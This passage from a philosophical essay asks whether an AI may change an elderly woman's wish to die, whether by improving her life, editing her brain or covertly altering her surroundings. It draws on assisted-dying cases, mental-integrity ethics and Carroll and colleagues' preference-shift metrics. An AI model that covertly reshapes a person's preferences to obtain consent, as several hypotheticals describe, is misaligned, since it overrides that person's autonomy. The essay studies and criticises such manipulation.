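Most wishes to die probably have several grounds. Suppose, for illustration, that Ines's attachment to life counts 8 in favour of living, while solitude counts 5 against, having nothing to do counts 4 and tiredness counts 2. The total is −3, so she wants to die. If the AI ends her solitude, the total rises to +2 and she wants to live, though she is still tired and still minds having nothing to do. Those reasons for dying are outweighed, in Chappell's sense, but haven't lapsed. The AI has nonetheless left the weighing to her, so it doesn't seem to have overridden her. But an AI that aimed only to get her consent might stop at +2 and leave her with complaints it could easily have dealt with.

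Grounds don't always add up so simply. Dietrich and List allow for cases in which the weight of one property depends on which others are present, such as that of the Canadian Amir Farsoud. In 2022 Farsoud, then 54, applied for medical assistance in dying, Canada's legal programme of assisted death. He had constant pain from an old back injury, but he was afraid of losing his home because the owner of his rooming house had put it up for sale. CathNews' *Ontario man applying for medically assisted death as alternative to being homeless* (2022) reports that he called his quality of life "awful, non-existent and terrible" but denied that this was why he had applied. BioEdge's *Canadian man applies for euthanasia because he fears becoming homeless* quotes him as saying "I don't want to be homeless more than I don't want to die" and reports that the pain would have been bearable without the fear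 of homelessness.

Strangers raised over $60,000 for him online, and The Independent reported that he then reconsidered. When a reporter for The National's *The choice to die* later visited him, he was living in a modest flat and still struggling with extreme back pain. His request lapsed once the threat to his housing was gone, even though the pain remained, much as the argument predicts. He seems to have ranked a housed life above death and death above homelessness, and the donations made a housed life possible.

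The Link's *Backed Into a Corner* reports, though, that Farsoud had been considering an assisted death since Canada legalised it in 2016, and that his housing problem hastened a decision already on his mind. Besides the money, it may have helped him to learn that so many strangers wanted him to live. Whether a society may offer death to someone it has failed to house is a separate dispute. What matters for consent is that nobody had to change what Farsoud wanted from life.

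Evidence from a larger group comes from Oregon, where physician-assisted suicide became legal for competent, terminally ill patients in 1997. In 1999 Linda Ganzini's team sent questionnaires to the state's nearly 4,000 eligible physicians, and about two-thirds replied. Ganzini and colleagues (2001) found that 144 of these physicians had received a request, and that about one request in ten ended in assisted suicide. The team's first report, published in 2000, showed that 46 per cent of patients whose doctors had made at least one substantive intervention, such as controlling pain, referring them to a hospice or trying an antidepressant, changed their minds about assisted suicide, compared with 15 per cent of those whose doctors had made none.

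If the interventions caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of about three patients in ten. The survey can't establish that, because the interventions weren't randomly assigned. Doctors may have done more for patients who already seemed unsure, and the figures come from doctors' reports of their patients' wishes. The interventions also include antidepressants as well as pain relief and hospice care, so some of these cases are closer to Treatment than to Improvement. Still, a gap of 31 percentage points is large enough that the help probably accounts for some of it.

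More than half of the patients who got help did not change their minds. Some may have had reasons that no doctor could remove, since better pain relief does little for someone who dreads depending on others. In 2000, researchers interviewed 35 Oregon physicians about such requests, and the physicians described determined patients who wanted to control when and how they died and to avoid relying on others.

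### A life that feels complete

The hardest case for the argument is a person who says nothing is wrong and her life is finished. The Netherlands has long debated whether older people in this position should have a legal right to an assisted death. For *Ready to give up on life*, Van Wijngaarden, Leget and Goossensen (2015) held long interviews with 25 such people, whose average age was 82, to study what the experience is like. In a later paper on the same group, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues list the criteria for taking part in the study. Among other things, participants had to regard their lives as completed, suffer from the prospect of living on and currently wish to die, and they could not be terminally ill.

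The people interviewed were less satisfied with their lives than the word "completed" suggests. The researchers described a tangle of being unable and being unwilling to connect with one's actual life, which included aching loneliness, the pain of not mattering, tiredness and an aversion to the dependence that people feared was coming. Several of these are circumstances, and the first two are very close to Ines's complaints. In an interview with The Hastings Center, van Wijngaarden said that some people speak of an assisted death as a way to "safeguard themselves" from expected further suffering. Such a wish may depend on a forecast, and an AI that could reliably prevent the suffering would remove the reason for it.

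This doesn't show that every such wish depends on circumstances. The interviewees had volunteered a different description of themselves, and the study recorded what accompanied their wishes but didn't test what would have ended them. *Still ready to give up on life?*, a follow-up by van Wijngaarden, Merzel and colleagues that drew on interviews from 2013 to 2019, found that wishes of this kind develop in varied ways. Loneliness may make someone feel that life is over, but a person who already feels that way may also withdraw from company. In the second case, finding her new friends would address an effect of her wish to die but not the wish itself.

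Suppose Ines had answered the outsider differently. She is not lonely and could find work if she wanted it, but she has done everything she cared to do. She ranks death above every life the AI could offer, so her wish to die doesn't depend on her circumstances. The AI could still introduce her to people, and she might come to love one of them and want to live. The argument from conditional wishes doesn't show that this would be wrong, since people often acquire attachments they never asked for. But it doesn't justify it either, because the AI would have changed her fundamental preferences.

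One could defend the argument by treating her lack of projects as the circumstance on which her wish to die depends, but this works only if the AI can give her something to live for that she already wants. It might work for Ines as she first described herself, since the AI could find her work she already wanted. Someone who has run out of categorical desires, like the woman in Williams's essay, lacks only a desire, and the AI can't supply one without changing what she wants.

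## Acting on the brain and acting on the surroundings

If Ines feels that her life is complete, we can't distinguish Improvement from Edit by asking what her wish to die depends on, because new friends and an implant would both give her a new desire. But she would get to know the friends by seeing, hearing and thinking about them, whereas the implant would act on her brain without her noticing. Many people would say that this is what makes Edit wrong, because they think it matters morally how an influence reaches a person.

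### Direct and indirect intervention

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel developed a version of this view in a 2014 article that Douglas and Forsberg (2021) call seminal. The law already gives people a right to bodily integrity. If someone drugs another person to change how they feel, the legal wrong is normally only the effect on the body, though the effect on the mind may matter far more. Douglas quotes Bublitz and Merkel asking, "Why is scarring souls so different from scarring the surface of the skin?" They propose a matching right for the mind, which they call a right to mental self-determination.

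Bublitz and Merkel separate direct interventions from indirect ones because a right against all influence would be absurd, since every conversation would infringe it. A direct intervention reaches the brain without passing through the senses, as when someone secretly sprays a stranger with the hormone oxytocin or holds a magnetic coil over their head. An indirect intervention is something the person perceives and their mind then processes. They think people have more control over indirect influences. They also point out that someone who paints a house changes the minds of passers-by while doing something he is entitled to do, so the law has to weigh his interests against theirs. Someone who holds a magnetic coil over a stranger's head normally has no comparable interest.

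By this standard, Improvement is indirect and Edit is direct. The proposed right would forbid Edit if Ines hadn't agreed to it. If she had agreed to Treatment, the right would allow it, because Bublitz and Merkel accept that informed consent can justify a direct intervention within certain limits, as Focquaert and Schermer (2015) note in *Moral Enhancement*.

Neil Levy denies that it matters in itself whether someone's mind is changed by acting on the brain or on the surroundings. In *Changing our minds*, Levy (2010) calls evidence and argument the traditional way of changing someone's mind, and he opposes the presumption that this way is better just because it stays outside the skull. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, sets out two versions of Levy's parity principle. According to the strong version, the mind literally extends into the notebooks and other props people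 think with, so altering those props is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering the brain. The weak version makes no claim about where the mind ends, and treats the two as on a par only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to a change in the brain also apply to a change in the surroundings.

Heinrichs points out that the strong version depends on the unstated premise that everything that contributes to how a mind works has the same moral value. That is hard to believe, because covering the paper on which someone is doing sums seems less serious than using magnetic pulses to disable the part of their brain that calculates. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version.

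Weak parity is more plausible, but it supports the equivalence of Improvement and Edit less than its name suggests. It requires us to check whether each objection to Edit also applies to Improvement. Some clearly don't, such as the objection that the implant leaves Ines as lonely as before. So someone can accept weak parity and still think Edit is much worse, as long as their reason isn't merely that the implant is inside her head.

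Levy (2016), in *St Cross Seminar*, defended parity against Bublitz and Merkel. He argued that an influence can destroy a person's control even if their mind processes it in the usual way. He added that indirect influences currently threaten people's autonomy more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb. A write-up of the talk, Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Cognitive Enhancement*, gives his example of making a man more individualistic, either by having him read the complete works of Ayn Rand or by operating on his brain while he sleeps. Levy thinks the man has the same level of control in both cases.

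One objection in that report is that a reader can stop halfway through and decide that individualism is wrong, which a sleeping patient can't do. A commenter replies that other things are then no longer equal, so the parity principle doesn't apply. The commenter is right about the principle, but the objection still matters for Ines because other things aren't equal in her case. Improvement takes months, and she can stop seeing the new people at any point, whereas Edit is over by morning.

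### The spray and the paint

Levy's opponents could still look for some feature that makes acting on the brain worse even when its effects are the same. Douglas tests the most likely candidates with three cases set in prisons. In Calming Spray, the superintendent releases a visible, odourless spray into the corridors. It acts on a region of the brain to reduce extreme aggressive impulses, and violence falls. She has announced it in advance, and it is lawful and has no known health risks. Douglas thinks most people would still object, so secrecy and danger can't be the whole explanation.

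To test whether bodily invasion explains what is objectionable about Calming Spray, Douglas imagines a second superintendent who is trying to stop an outbreak of a respiratory virus. Her Antiviral Spray enters the bloodstream and makes infected prisoners less infectious, but doesn't make them any better. It invades the body in the same way and to the same degree as Calming Spray, and it prevents a comparable amount of harm. Douglas expects most people to find it somewhat objectionable, but less so than Calming Spray. If they do, something other than bodily invasion must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is that Calming Spray alters the prisoners' minds.

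In Calming Walls, a superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green, and the sight of the paint dampens aggression as much as the spray did and for as long. Douglas finds this innocuous, but he doesn't defend that judgment and addresses his argument only to people who share it. They have to identify something wrong with the spray's influence on the mind that isn't also wrong with the paint's.

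They might say that the superintendent has authority over the colour of the walls but not over the chemistry of prisoners' brains. Douglas asks why brain chemistry falls outside her proper sphere of influence. If the reason is that prisoners have rights over their bodies, this repeats the objection from bodily invasion. If the reason is that the spray interferes with their minds in a bad way, we need to know what makes it bad, since she is allowed to change their minds in other ways, such as by truthfully telling a prisoner that he will be released tomorrow. Any good answer would probably condemn the same interference by anyone, in which case the appeal to her sphere of influence adds nothing.

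The best-known objection is that the spray changes motives without engaging reason. Douglas grants that the spray may leave prisoners better able to reason, because violent impulses no longer get in the way, but on this objection the initial drop in aggression still doesn't come about through their reasoning. Robert Sparrow argues that an educator has to be ready to justify the lesson to the pupil, who might answer back, whereas biomedical intervention treats a person as an object to adjust. But green paint doesn't give prisoners a reason to be calm either, and they couldn't argue with it. Seeing it calms them through some unconscious mechanism. Both influences are arational, meaning that they change a motive without giving the person a reason or engaging their reasoning.

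One clear remaining difference is that the paint works by being seen, whereas the spray, though also visible, would work just as well on a prisoner who never saw it. If perception matters because it makes an influence transparent, this difference is small. The prisoners can see both the paint and the spray, so they can tell when either is in use. With the paint, they can also observe one early step in the process, their own awareness of the colour, but the later steps are as hidden from them as the action of the spray.

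Or perhaps people can resist what reaches them through perception. Douglas finds three points at which a prisoner might try to resist the paint:

- He could avoid looking at it. That would mean keeping his eyes shut for long periods, and he could avoid the spray by equally extreme means, such as wearing a gas mask all day.
- He could look at the wall and refuse to believe that it is green. Hardly anyone thinks that people can choose their perceptual beliefs like this, and merely taking in the colour may be enough to calm him anyway.
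- He could accept that the wall is green and stop this from calming him. But he has no direct control over an unconscious mechanism. He could work himself into a rage to counteract it, and this might work against the spray as well.

Douglas then stipulates that the two influences are equally hard to resist, and the spray still seems worse. So people comparing these two cases can't be responding to a difference in resistibility. Such a difference might still matter where it exists. For example, Ines can turn down an invitation far more easily than she can resist an implant that has already acted.

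If no explanation works, Douglas sees three options, all of them awkward:

- The spray's effect on the mind is no more troubling than the paint's. What is wrong with the spray must then be mainly that it enters the body, so it is hardly worse than Antiviral Spray.
- The paint's effect on the mind is as troubling as the spray's. That casts doubt on many influences that people think harmless, such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria.
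- The spray's effect on the mind is worse, but nobody can satisfactorily explain why.

Douglas doesn't say which is least bad. He also cautions that comparing one drug with one change of decor can't show how all such interventions compare, though he thinks the argument would apply equally well to a university or a company.

### Ines's rooms

Ambient applies the green paint approach to Ines's home, using light and scent. These reach her through her eyes and nose, so the channel view seems to group Ambient with Improvement. But like Edit, Ambient removes her wish to die and leaves her life as empty as before, which is what most people dislike about Edit.

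Suppose the AI replaces the scent with an odourless vapour that enters Ines's bloodstream and lifts her mood by the same amount. Later it replaces the vapour with an implant that does the same. Ines can't tell that anything has changed, because each morning she feels better and doesn't know why. According to the channel view, the AI crossed the important line when it switched from scent to vapour. It did begin to trespass on her body then, which is a real wrong. But it is hard to believe that the switch turned her consent to another century of life from valid to invalid.

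Bublitz and Merkel may have a reply. As Douglas notes, they never say that perception is enough to make an intervention indirect, since on their view the stimulus must also pass through the person's mind. They could say that a scent that lifts Ines's mood by a brute mechanism doesn't pass through her mind in the required sense. This is a sensible reply about Ambient, but it gives up the idea that the channel makes the difference. The difference would then depend on what her mind does with the stimulus.

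Of Douglas's three options, the second seems the easiest to accept in Ines's case. One can object to Ambient without objecting to green paint in a prison, because the two differ in ways unrelated to perception. The paint weakens impulses to attack people, which the prisoners had no right to act on, whereas the AI's lighting weakens a refusal that Ines had a right to make. The lighting also makes a bigger change. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* notes that philosophers usually describe the right over one's mind as protection against significant interference. Making someone a little calmer in a corridor may not be significant, but reversing a decision about whether to go on living surely is.

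Douglas has since moved in this direction. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), he defends a right against mental interference, relying partly on intuitions about cases and partly on the idea that people who own themselves own their minds. The right protects people from some changes to their mental states made by processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Acting on the brain without consent is the clearest infringement, but Douglas thinks that subliminal images can also infringe the right, as can computer games that condition players with loot boxes (purchases with random contents). Ambient would probably count as an infringement on this account, although the light and scent reach Ines through her senses.

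Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel argue that a right to mental integrity is unnecessary, because more familiar rights already provide the protection, and that it would demand too much, because people are generally free to influence one another. Aas replies to them in *In defence of mental integrity*. The two sprays are evidence against the first objection, at least if the familiar right is the one over the body. An account like Douglas's partly answers the second, because it leaves people free to influence each other by argument and example.

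Some changes to the lighting belong with Improvement rather than Ambient. If Ines hated her gloomy rooms, brightening them would address a complaint of hers. Douglas considers a similar possibility for the paint. On some theories of beauty, a soothing colour gives people a reason to feel soothed, and a prisoner with good taste would be responding to that reason. He sets this aside by assuming that the effect is brute, so the colour soothes without giving a reason. Even if the light did give Ines a reason, it would make little difference, since a pleasant room is only a small reason to stay alive and the light changed her mind about living another century.

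So the channel alone doesn't settle whether an influence is acceptable. Ambient reaches Ines through her senses and is still objectionable, while Treatment acts on her brain and seems fine if she agrees to it. Even if nobody can tell the spray from the paint, a defender of equivalence can't conclude that nobody can tell Edit from Improvement. The spray and the paint are both arational, and Improvement isn't, because company and useful work are reasons to live as well as things that cheer Ines up. Its counterpart in the prison would be another scheme that Douglas describes, a class in which prisoners read books chosen to inspire empathy for victims of violence. He thinks it plausible that this class would be less problematic than the spray, and his argument about the paint doesn't undermine that.

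A rule against the AI touching Ines's brain without her agreement would be easy to state and fairly easy to check, and it would stop Edit. But an AI that wanted her consent could still influence her through the lighting, the air and the background music, where she would be much less likely to notice.

### Bodies, precision and switches

Someone could accept Douglas's first option and say that Edit is wrong mainly because of what it does to Ines's body. A brain implant is far more intrusive than a breath of vapour, and surgery is dangerous. Heinrichs points out that Levy himself prefers a low-risk procedure to a high-risk one with the same effect. But suppose surgeons gave Ines an implant years ago, with her consent, to control a tremor. The AI can then change a setting without an operation, and the extra current is tiny. The AI still interferes with her body without permission, though only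 slightly, and removes her wish to die as completely as before. It is hard to see how the extra current could account for most of what is wrong here.

Precision doesn't reliably distinguish acting on the brain from acting on the surroundings either. Actual brain stimulation is crude, and Focquaert and Schermer warn that stimulating one part of a network affects others, so altering a moral disposition such as empathy might alter a person's whole system of beliefs. That is a good reason to be wary of implants now, but Edit assumes a tool that removes one wish and nothing else. Such precision makes the problem of consent worse, because the AI can remove exactly what prevents the person from consenting. An AI that knew Ines well enough might choose her friends just as precisely.

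Some ways of acting on the brain leave the outcome open. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* quotes a proposal by Earp and colleagues that drugs and neurotechnology should have a "facilitating, rather than determining" role in moral learning. For example, an implant might help Ines concentrate so that she could think the renewal through properly, and she might end up more certain that she wanted to die. Most people would probably object to this implant less than to Edit, and perhaps less than to Ambient, even though the implant acts on her brain and Ambient doesn't.

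Brain interventions are sometimes easier to undo than changes to a person's surroundings, so we can't always object to them on the grounds that they are harder to reverse. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors treated him with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send current into the brain. He became euphoric, spent much of his savings on clothes and parties, and took out several mortgages to buy houses. While the stimulation was on, he denied that he had changed. When it was off, his movement problems came back, and he admitted that his judgment had been impaired. If the AI's introductions went well, Ines would still love these people years later, and nobody could undo those friendships as quickly as doctors can switch off the stimulation.

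The case also shows why a switch may not protect the person with the implant. With the current on, the man saw nothing wrong, so he had no reason to want it off. Ines would be in the same position after Edit, because the AI would have removed the wish that might have made her object. Reversibility would help her only if someone else were required to turn the implant off and ask her again before the renewal.

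### Active and passive means

Focquaert and Schermer agree that the difference between acting on the brain and acting on the surroundings doesn't matter in itself, but they think it matters as a rough guide to how much the person has to do. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to change habits of thought, works only if the patient makes an effort in the sessions and in daily life, whereas deep brain stimulation stops a tremor without any effort from the patient. They call the first active and the second passive, and place other methods on a scale between them. Neurofeedback falls near the middle because it shows people their own brain activity, but they have to practise changing it.

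They give two reasons for preferring active means. Someone who is changing gradually through her own efforts can think about the changes as they happen, keep some, reject others, and stop. They imagine a woman in therapy for anger who starts to miss being spontaneous and decides that she has changed enough. Passive means are also more likely to disrupt a person's identity, which they define as the life story through which she understands herself. The change may be so abrupt that she can't connect it with her earlier life, or so well hidden that other people notice it before she does.

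The distinction between active and passive means sorts Ines's cases better than the distinction between acting on her brain and acting on her surroundings. In Improvement she has to go out, talk to people and learn the work, and she can drop a dull acquaintance and keep a good one. In Edit and Ambient she does nothing. But Focquaert and Schermer don't think passive means are wrong in themselves. They would allow them with the person's informed consent, counselling before and after, and someone to warn her about changes she might miss and point them out when they occur. An AI that did all this would answer most of their objections to Edit.

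Several philosophers and legal scholars criticised the distinction in a 2015 online discussion, The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*. Bublitz argued that a person can reflect on the effects of a drug as well as on those of therapy. Elizabeth Shaw thought what matters is whether people get a chance to reflect, however active they are. Simon Gaus pointed out that people who take up yoga or receive a moral education often don't notice how it is changing them. This also applies to Improvement, since Ines may enjoy her evenings without noticing that she is thinking about death less and less.

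A slower version of Edit helps show which of them is right. Suppose the implant weakens Ines's wish to die a little each day over several months. She knows what it is doing and can stop it whenever she likes. This is clearly better than waking up one morning with the wish gone, even though she is just as passive. That suggests Shaw is right that the chance to reflect matters more than the effort. But the slow implant still seems to lack something that Improvement has. As the wish weakens, so does her motive for stopping the implant. Her motive for turning down invitations also weakens in Improvement, but there, when she wonders whether to carry on, she can think about the people she has met and whether they are worth staying for. With the slow implant, nothing in her life has changed, so she can only ask herself whether she would like to stop minding it.

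## Comparing with how the wish would have changed anyway

Ines's outlook would have changed during those months even if the AI had left her alone. People come to terms with their losses or grow bitter about them, and their health gets better or worse. So one could judge the AI by how far it has moved her from the outlook she would have reached without it, rather than by which channel it used. On this view, the AI has nothing to justify if she ends up with the outlook she would have reached anyway.

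### Natural shifts in what people want

AI researchers have adapted this test for recommender systems, such as the social media algorithm in Russell's example. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from Russell's worry that such a system will shift people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. They wanted to detect these shifts before a company releases the recommender, but they had no agreed definition of a bad shift. So they chose some changes they were willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treated distance from those as a warning sign. They accept that this will also flag some harmless changes.

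Their first candidate for a safe shift is no change at all, which they admit is very crude, because people's tastes change all the time. Their second is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this is how a user's preferences would develop if the user were "omniscient", with direct access to everything on offer, the ability to take it all in, and full control over how their preferences evolved. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in. A random feed still influences people, but it doesn't steer them towards any particular taste.

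For Ines, the ideal and the stand-in could lead to different results. If she could survey everyone she might meet and every occupation she might take up, she might already want to live, and Improvement would then bring her closer to her natural outlook. The stand-in would be an AI that introduced her to people chosen at random. If nobody intervened, which is probably what most people would mean by "naturally", she would stay alone in her rooms.

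To measure distance, Carroll and colleagues take the things a user chose and compare how much the user values them now with how much the user would have valued them after a safe shift:

D = Σₜ E[value of xₜ by current preferences − value of xₜ by safe-shift preferences]

Here xₜ is what the user chose at step t, and E is the average over chance. This measure seems to sort the two main cases correctly. After Edit, Ines is content with days she would otherwise have found unbearable, so the distance is large. After Improvement, she enjoys company she would have enjoyed anyway if she had had it, so the distance is small.

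Real users' preferences are hidden, so the researchers tested the idea on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as an angle, starting at around 130 degrees. They also made users more predictable near two other angles, so a recommender could do better by pushing tastes there. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction drove users' tastes into one narrow region. Under a random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way.

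The engagement-maximising recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, but users' choices under it scored −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed under the random recommender. The researchers then trained another recommender on the sum of three scores: engagement, the value of users' choices by their initial preferences, and their value by natural preferences. Engagement fell about 30 per cent to 5.28, while the score by natural preferences rose to 4.57. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise was likely because the new recommender was trained on that sum, so the size of the drop in engagement is the more useful finding.

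To apply this to Ines, the AI would have to predict how she would have changed without it. The researchers trained a model to make such predictions about their simulated users, and a recommender trained only against that model still reached a sum of 15.52. But the simulated users all followed one formula adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have, and the researchers say they can't guarantee the results would carry over to real people. Nobody could check the prediction about Ines afterwards, because once the AI has acted, nobody can observe how she would have changed without it.

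### A model in which outlooks change

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend the approach to any AI system that deals with a person over time. At each step, the person has a situation, described by an external state s, and an outlook θ. The AI takes an action a, and s, θ and a together determine the probabilities of the next situation and the next outlook. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone with outlook θ gives to a step in which the AI does a and the situation goes from s to s′. Someone with one outlook can score any step, including one they would live through with a different outlook. So Ines can say now what she thinks of a future in which she is alone and no longer minds.

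The model also includes an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each sequence of outlooks the person might go through under that policy. An AI influences the person if its policy changes those probabilities. This definition doesn't imply that influence is bad. Improving Ines's life counts as influence if her new friends change what she cares about, and so does an edit that removes her wish to die a week before it would have faded by itself.

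One way to use the baseline is to score every step by the outlook the person would have had at that moment without the AI:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This is the natural-shifts objective. It is appealing because an AI can't raise its score just by making Ines easier to please, since the score isn't based on her edited outlook. But the AI may still have a reason to change her. The 2024 paper adapts an example from Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant pushed him into a poet's life, he would come to hate it. But he would have kept his ambition without the AI, and the objective scores his life by that natural outlook. The AI should therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

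Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable outlook rates it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total of R_θ over the whole period, and an outlook is reachable if some policy of the AI could bring it about. If several policies pass, the AI should choose one for which no other passing policy is at least as good by every outlook and better by at least one. The paper presents this as a generalisation of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Scoring policies by the final outlook alone would let the AI score well by giving the person an outlook that favours what it did.

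### Three years of Ines's life

Suppose three years of Ines's life are at stake and she can have only two possible outlooks. By her old outlook, a bad year, alone with nothing to do, scores −5. A good year, with friends and work, scores +3, and death scores 0. By the edited outlook, a bad year scores +5, a good year scores +6, and death still scores 0. Friendships take time, so in Improvement the first year is bad and the next two are good. Editing alone leaves her with three bad years that she doesn't mind.

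| Course of events | Old outlook | Edited outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | −5 + 3 + 3 = +1 | 5 + 6 + 6 = +17 |
| Editing alone | −5 − 5 − 5 = −15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = +15 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Life goes on unaided | −5 − 5 − 5 = −15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = +15 |

If nothing is done when Ines's renewal falls due, her treatment lapses and she dies. A policy must then score at least 0 by both outlooks. Improvement passes, but editing alone fails because it scores −15 by her old outlook. Here the test separates the two routes much as her ranking of company, death and solitude did, because only Improvement gives her three years that she already rates, as a whole, above death.

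Improvement passes only narrowly, though. If the friendships took two years to form, it would score −7 by her old outlook and fail as well. It would take six years altogether before the good years made up for the bad ones. An AI that can't find her company quickly would be asking her to endure something she considers worse than death for the sake of what comes later.

Now suppose that Ines would go on living if the AI did nothing, as she would if a single treatment had made her permanently young. Inaction scores −15 by her old outlook and +15 by the edited one. Editing gets the same scores because it leaves her circumstances as they were, so it ties with inaction and passes the test. Improvement scores higher by both outlooks, so the AI should choose it. But if there were nobody left for Ines to meet, then by the test, editing her would be no worse than leaving her alone.

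That seems wrong, because the scores so far leave out what Ines thinks of being edited. R_θ can depend on what the AI does as well as on what follows, so suppose her old outlook subtracts 1 for the edit itself. Editing then scores −16 against −15 and fails. An edit on top of Improvement would score 0 and +17, which passes under either baseline but loses to Improvement alone. So a very small objection is enough to rule out editing. But this result depends on Ines's objection, and the baseline would not protect somebody who didn't object.

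When doing nothing keeps Ines alive, granting her request to die also fails the test, because death scores 0 and the edited outlook gives her life as it is +15. This result is odd because she has never held that outlook and would hold it only if the AI gave it to her.

A more capable AI makes this worse, because a policy has to satisfy every outlook the AI could produce, and a good enough implant could produce almost any outlook. If it could make Ines rate a year in company at −5 as well, Improvement would score −15 by that outlook and fail the comparison with death. Before long, only inaction is sure to pass. Carroll and colleagues concede that conservatism is the main drawback of their test, and Kanwal and Tran think it would often recommend doing nothing. Counting only the outlooks that Ines might reach without an edit would mean deciding beforehand that edited outlooks have no authority,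 which is the point in dispute.

If Ines's wish to die is unconditional, a good year also scores −5 by her old outlook. Improvement then scores −15 by that outlook and +17 by the edited one. If doing nothing means she dies, Improvement fails, as editing does, so neither is an acceptable way for the AI to keep her alive. If doing nothing means she lives, Improvement passes, because it ties with inaction by her old outlook and beats it by the edited one. So whether the AI may introduce her to people in the hope of changing her mind depends on what would happen if it did nothing, even though her opinion of friendship is the same in both cases.

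It isn't always clear what inaction would involve. If the AI has run Ines's home for ten years, switching itself off would change her life a great deal, and it has already partly shaped her present outlook. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice and recommend more caution about influence when it is. The natural-shifts objective has an extra problem if inaction means death, since a dead person has no later outlook to score by. The AI could keep using her last outlook, but that would assume she would never have changed her mind.

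### When the natural course is a bad one

Natural change includes illness. Suppose Ines is sliding into a depression that the AI could treat. Without the AI, she will be depressed two years from now and may rate even a good year below zero. If the AI scores outcomes by that depressed outlook, it has little reason to help her find friends, and curing her depression counts as a departure from the baseline.

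Dementia can distort the baseline in the other direction. A man in the early stages might say that he would rather die than live for years without recognising his family. The disease may leave him placid, and in his natural outlook those years will then seem quite good. Using the baseline would mean judging what the AI does against his later contentment, although that contentment comes from damage to his brain. The disease would have done to him roughly what Edit does to Ines, except that nobody intended it.

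Kanwal and Tran make a similar concession about their framework. They say that a baseline of no intervention helps to limit manipulation but isn't enough when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. In such cases, they say, intervening may be necessary to protect a person's agency.

Even in healthy people, some natural changes of mind are noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others were simply inconsistent. The researchers argue that an AI should follow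 changes that come from reflection but ignore those from tiredness or wandering attention. If they are right, we should give little weight to the fact that Ines would have changed her mind anyway until we know why she would have.

The model's verdicts also depend on where one draws the line between s and θ. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly but leave open which changes should count as changes of outlook. For example, they think it debatable whether somebody's outlook has changed if she doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it. They say that anyone who uses the model in practice has to commit to some division.

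Ines's feeling of loneliness could count as part of her outlook or part of her situation. If it belongs to her outlook, an implant that removes only that feeling leaves her with three bad years, which score −15 by her old outlook. But one might count it as part of her situation, like a pain, and say that it is what makes her years bad. The same implant then gives her three good years, starting at once, which her old outlook scores at +9, far better than the +1 for Improvement. The two scores differ only because the feeling is classified differently. Kanwal and Tran partly avoid this problem by giving beliefs their own variable, so that learning she has friends needn't count as a change in Ines's preferences. But they count immediate wants for comfort and relief as preferences, and someone who thinks of loneliness as a kind of pain could reasonably disagree.

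Even if we could settle where the line goes, the 2024 paper gives a further reason to doubt that the formal structure could tell good influence from bad. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now rates being shown them at −100, and he now wouldn't want to see them even if he became a believer. As a believer, he would rate being shown them at +100 and would want the system to keep showing them. Most people would say the system should not show him the theories.

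Diana is tired, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she won't feel like it. Many people would say that it should. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same situations, outlooks, actions and scores as Bob's. If the right answers differ, no rule based only on those things can get both right. Unambiguous desirability recommends inaction in both cases, which protects Bob but also means that Diana isn't nudged.

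Diana's energetic outlook may be a better guide to what she cares about than her tired one, as her defenders would say, but that depends on a judgement about tiredness that the scores don't include. The scores could also be the same in Edit and Treatment, with the AI in both cases moving Ines from an outlook that rates her days at −5 to one that rates them at +5. To say that the drug restores something and the implant overrides something, we also have to know that depression had dulled her response to good things, whereas her loneliness was a response to being alone.

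### How often a wish to die passes

The natural baseline would matter a great deal in practice if most wishes to die went away by themselves. Briggs, Ward and Kenny (2021), in *The ‘Wish to Die’ in later life*, followed 8,174 people aged 50 or over who were living at home in Ireland. At the first interview, 279 people, or about one in 29, said they had felt in the past month that they would rather be dead. A further 175 first said so two years later. Of all those with a newly reported wish whom the researchers could reassess after another two years, 72 per cent no longer reported it. The researchers lost touch with nearly a fifth of the group, but even if all of those people had still wanted to die, the wish would have gone in 59 per cent of the group.

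A quarter of the people who reported a wish to die in the first round but not the second reported it again later. About a fifth of those with a wish to die in the first round were taking antidepressants and just under a tenth had received counselling, so "unaided" here means only without an AI.

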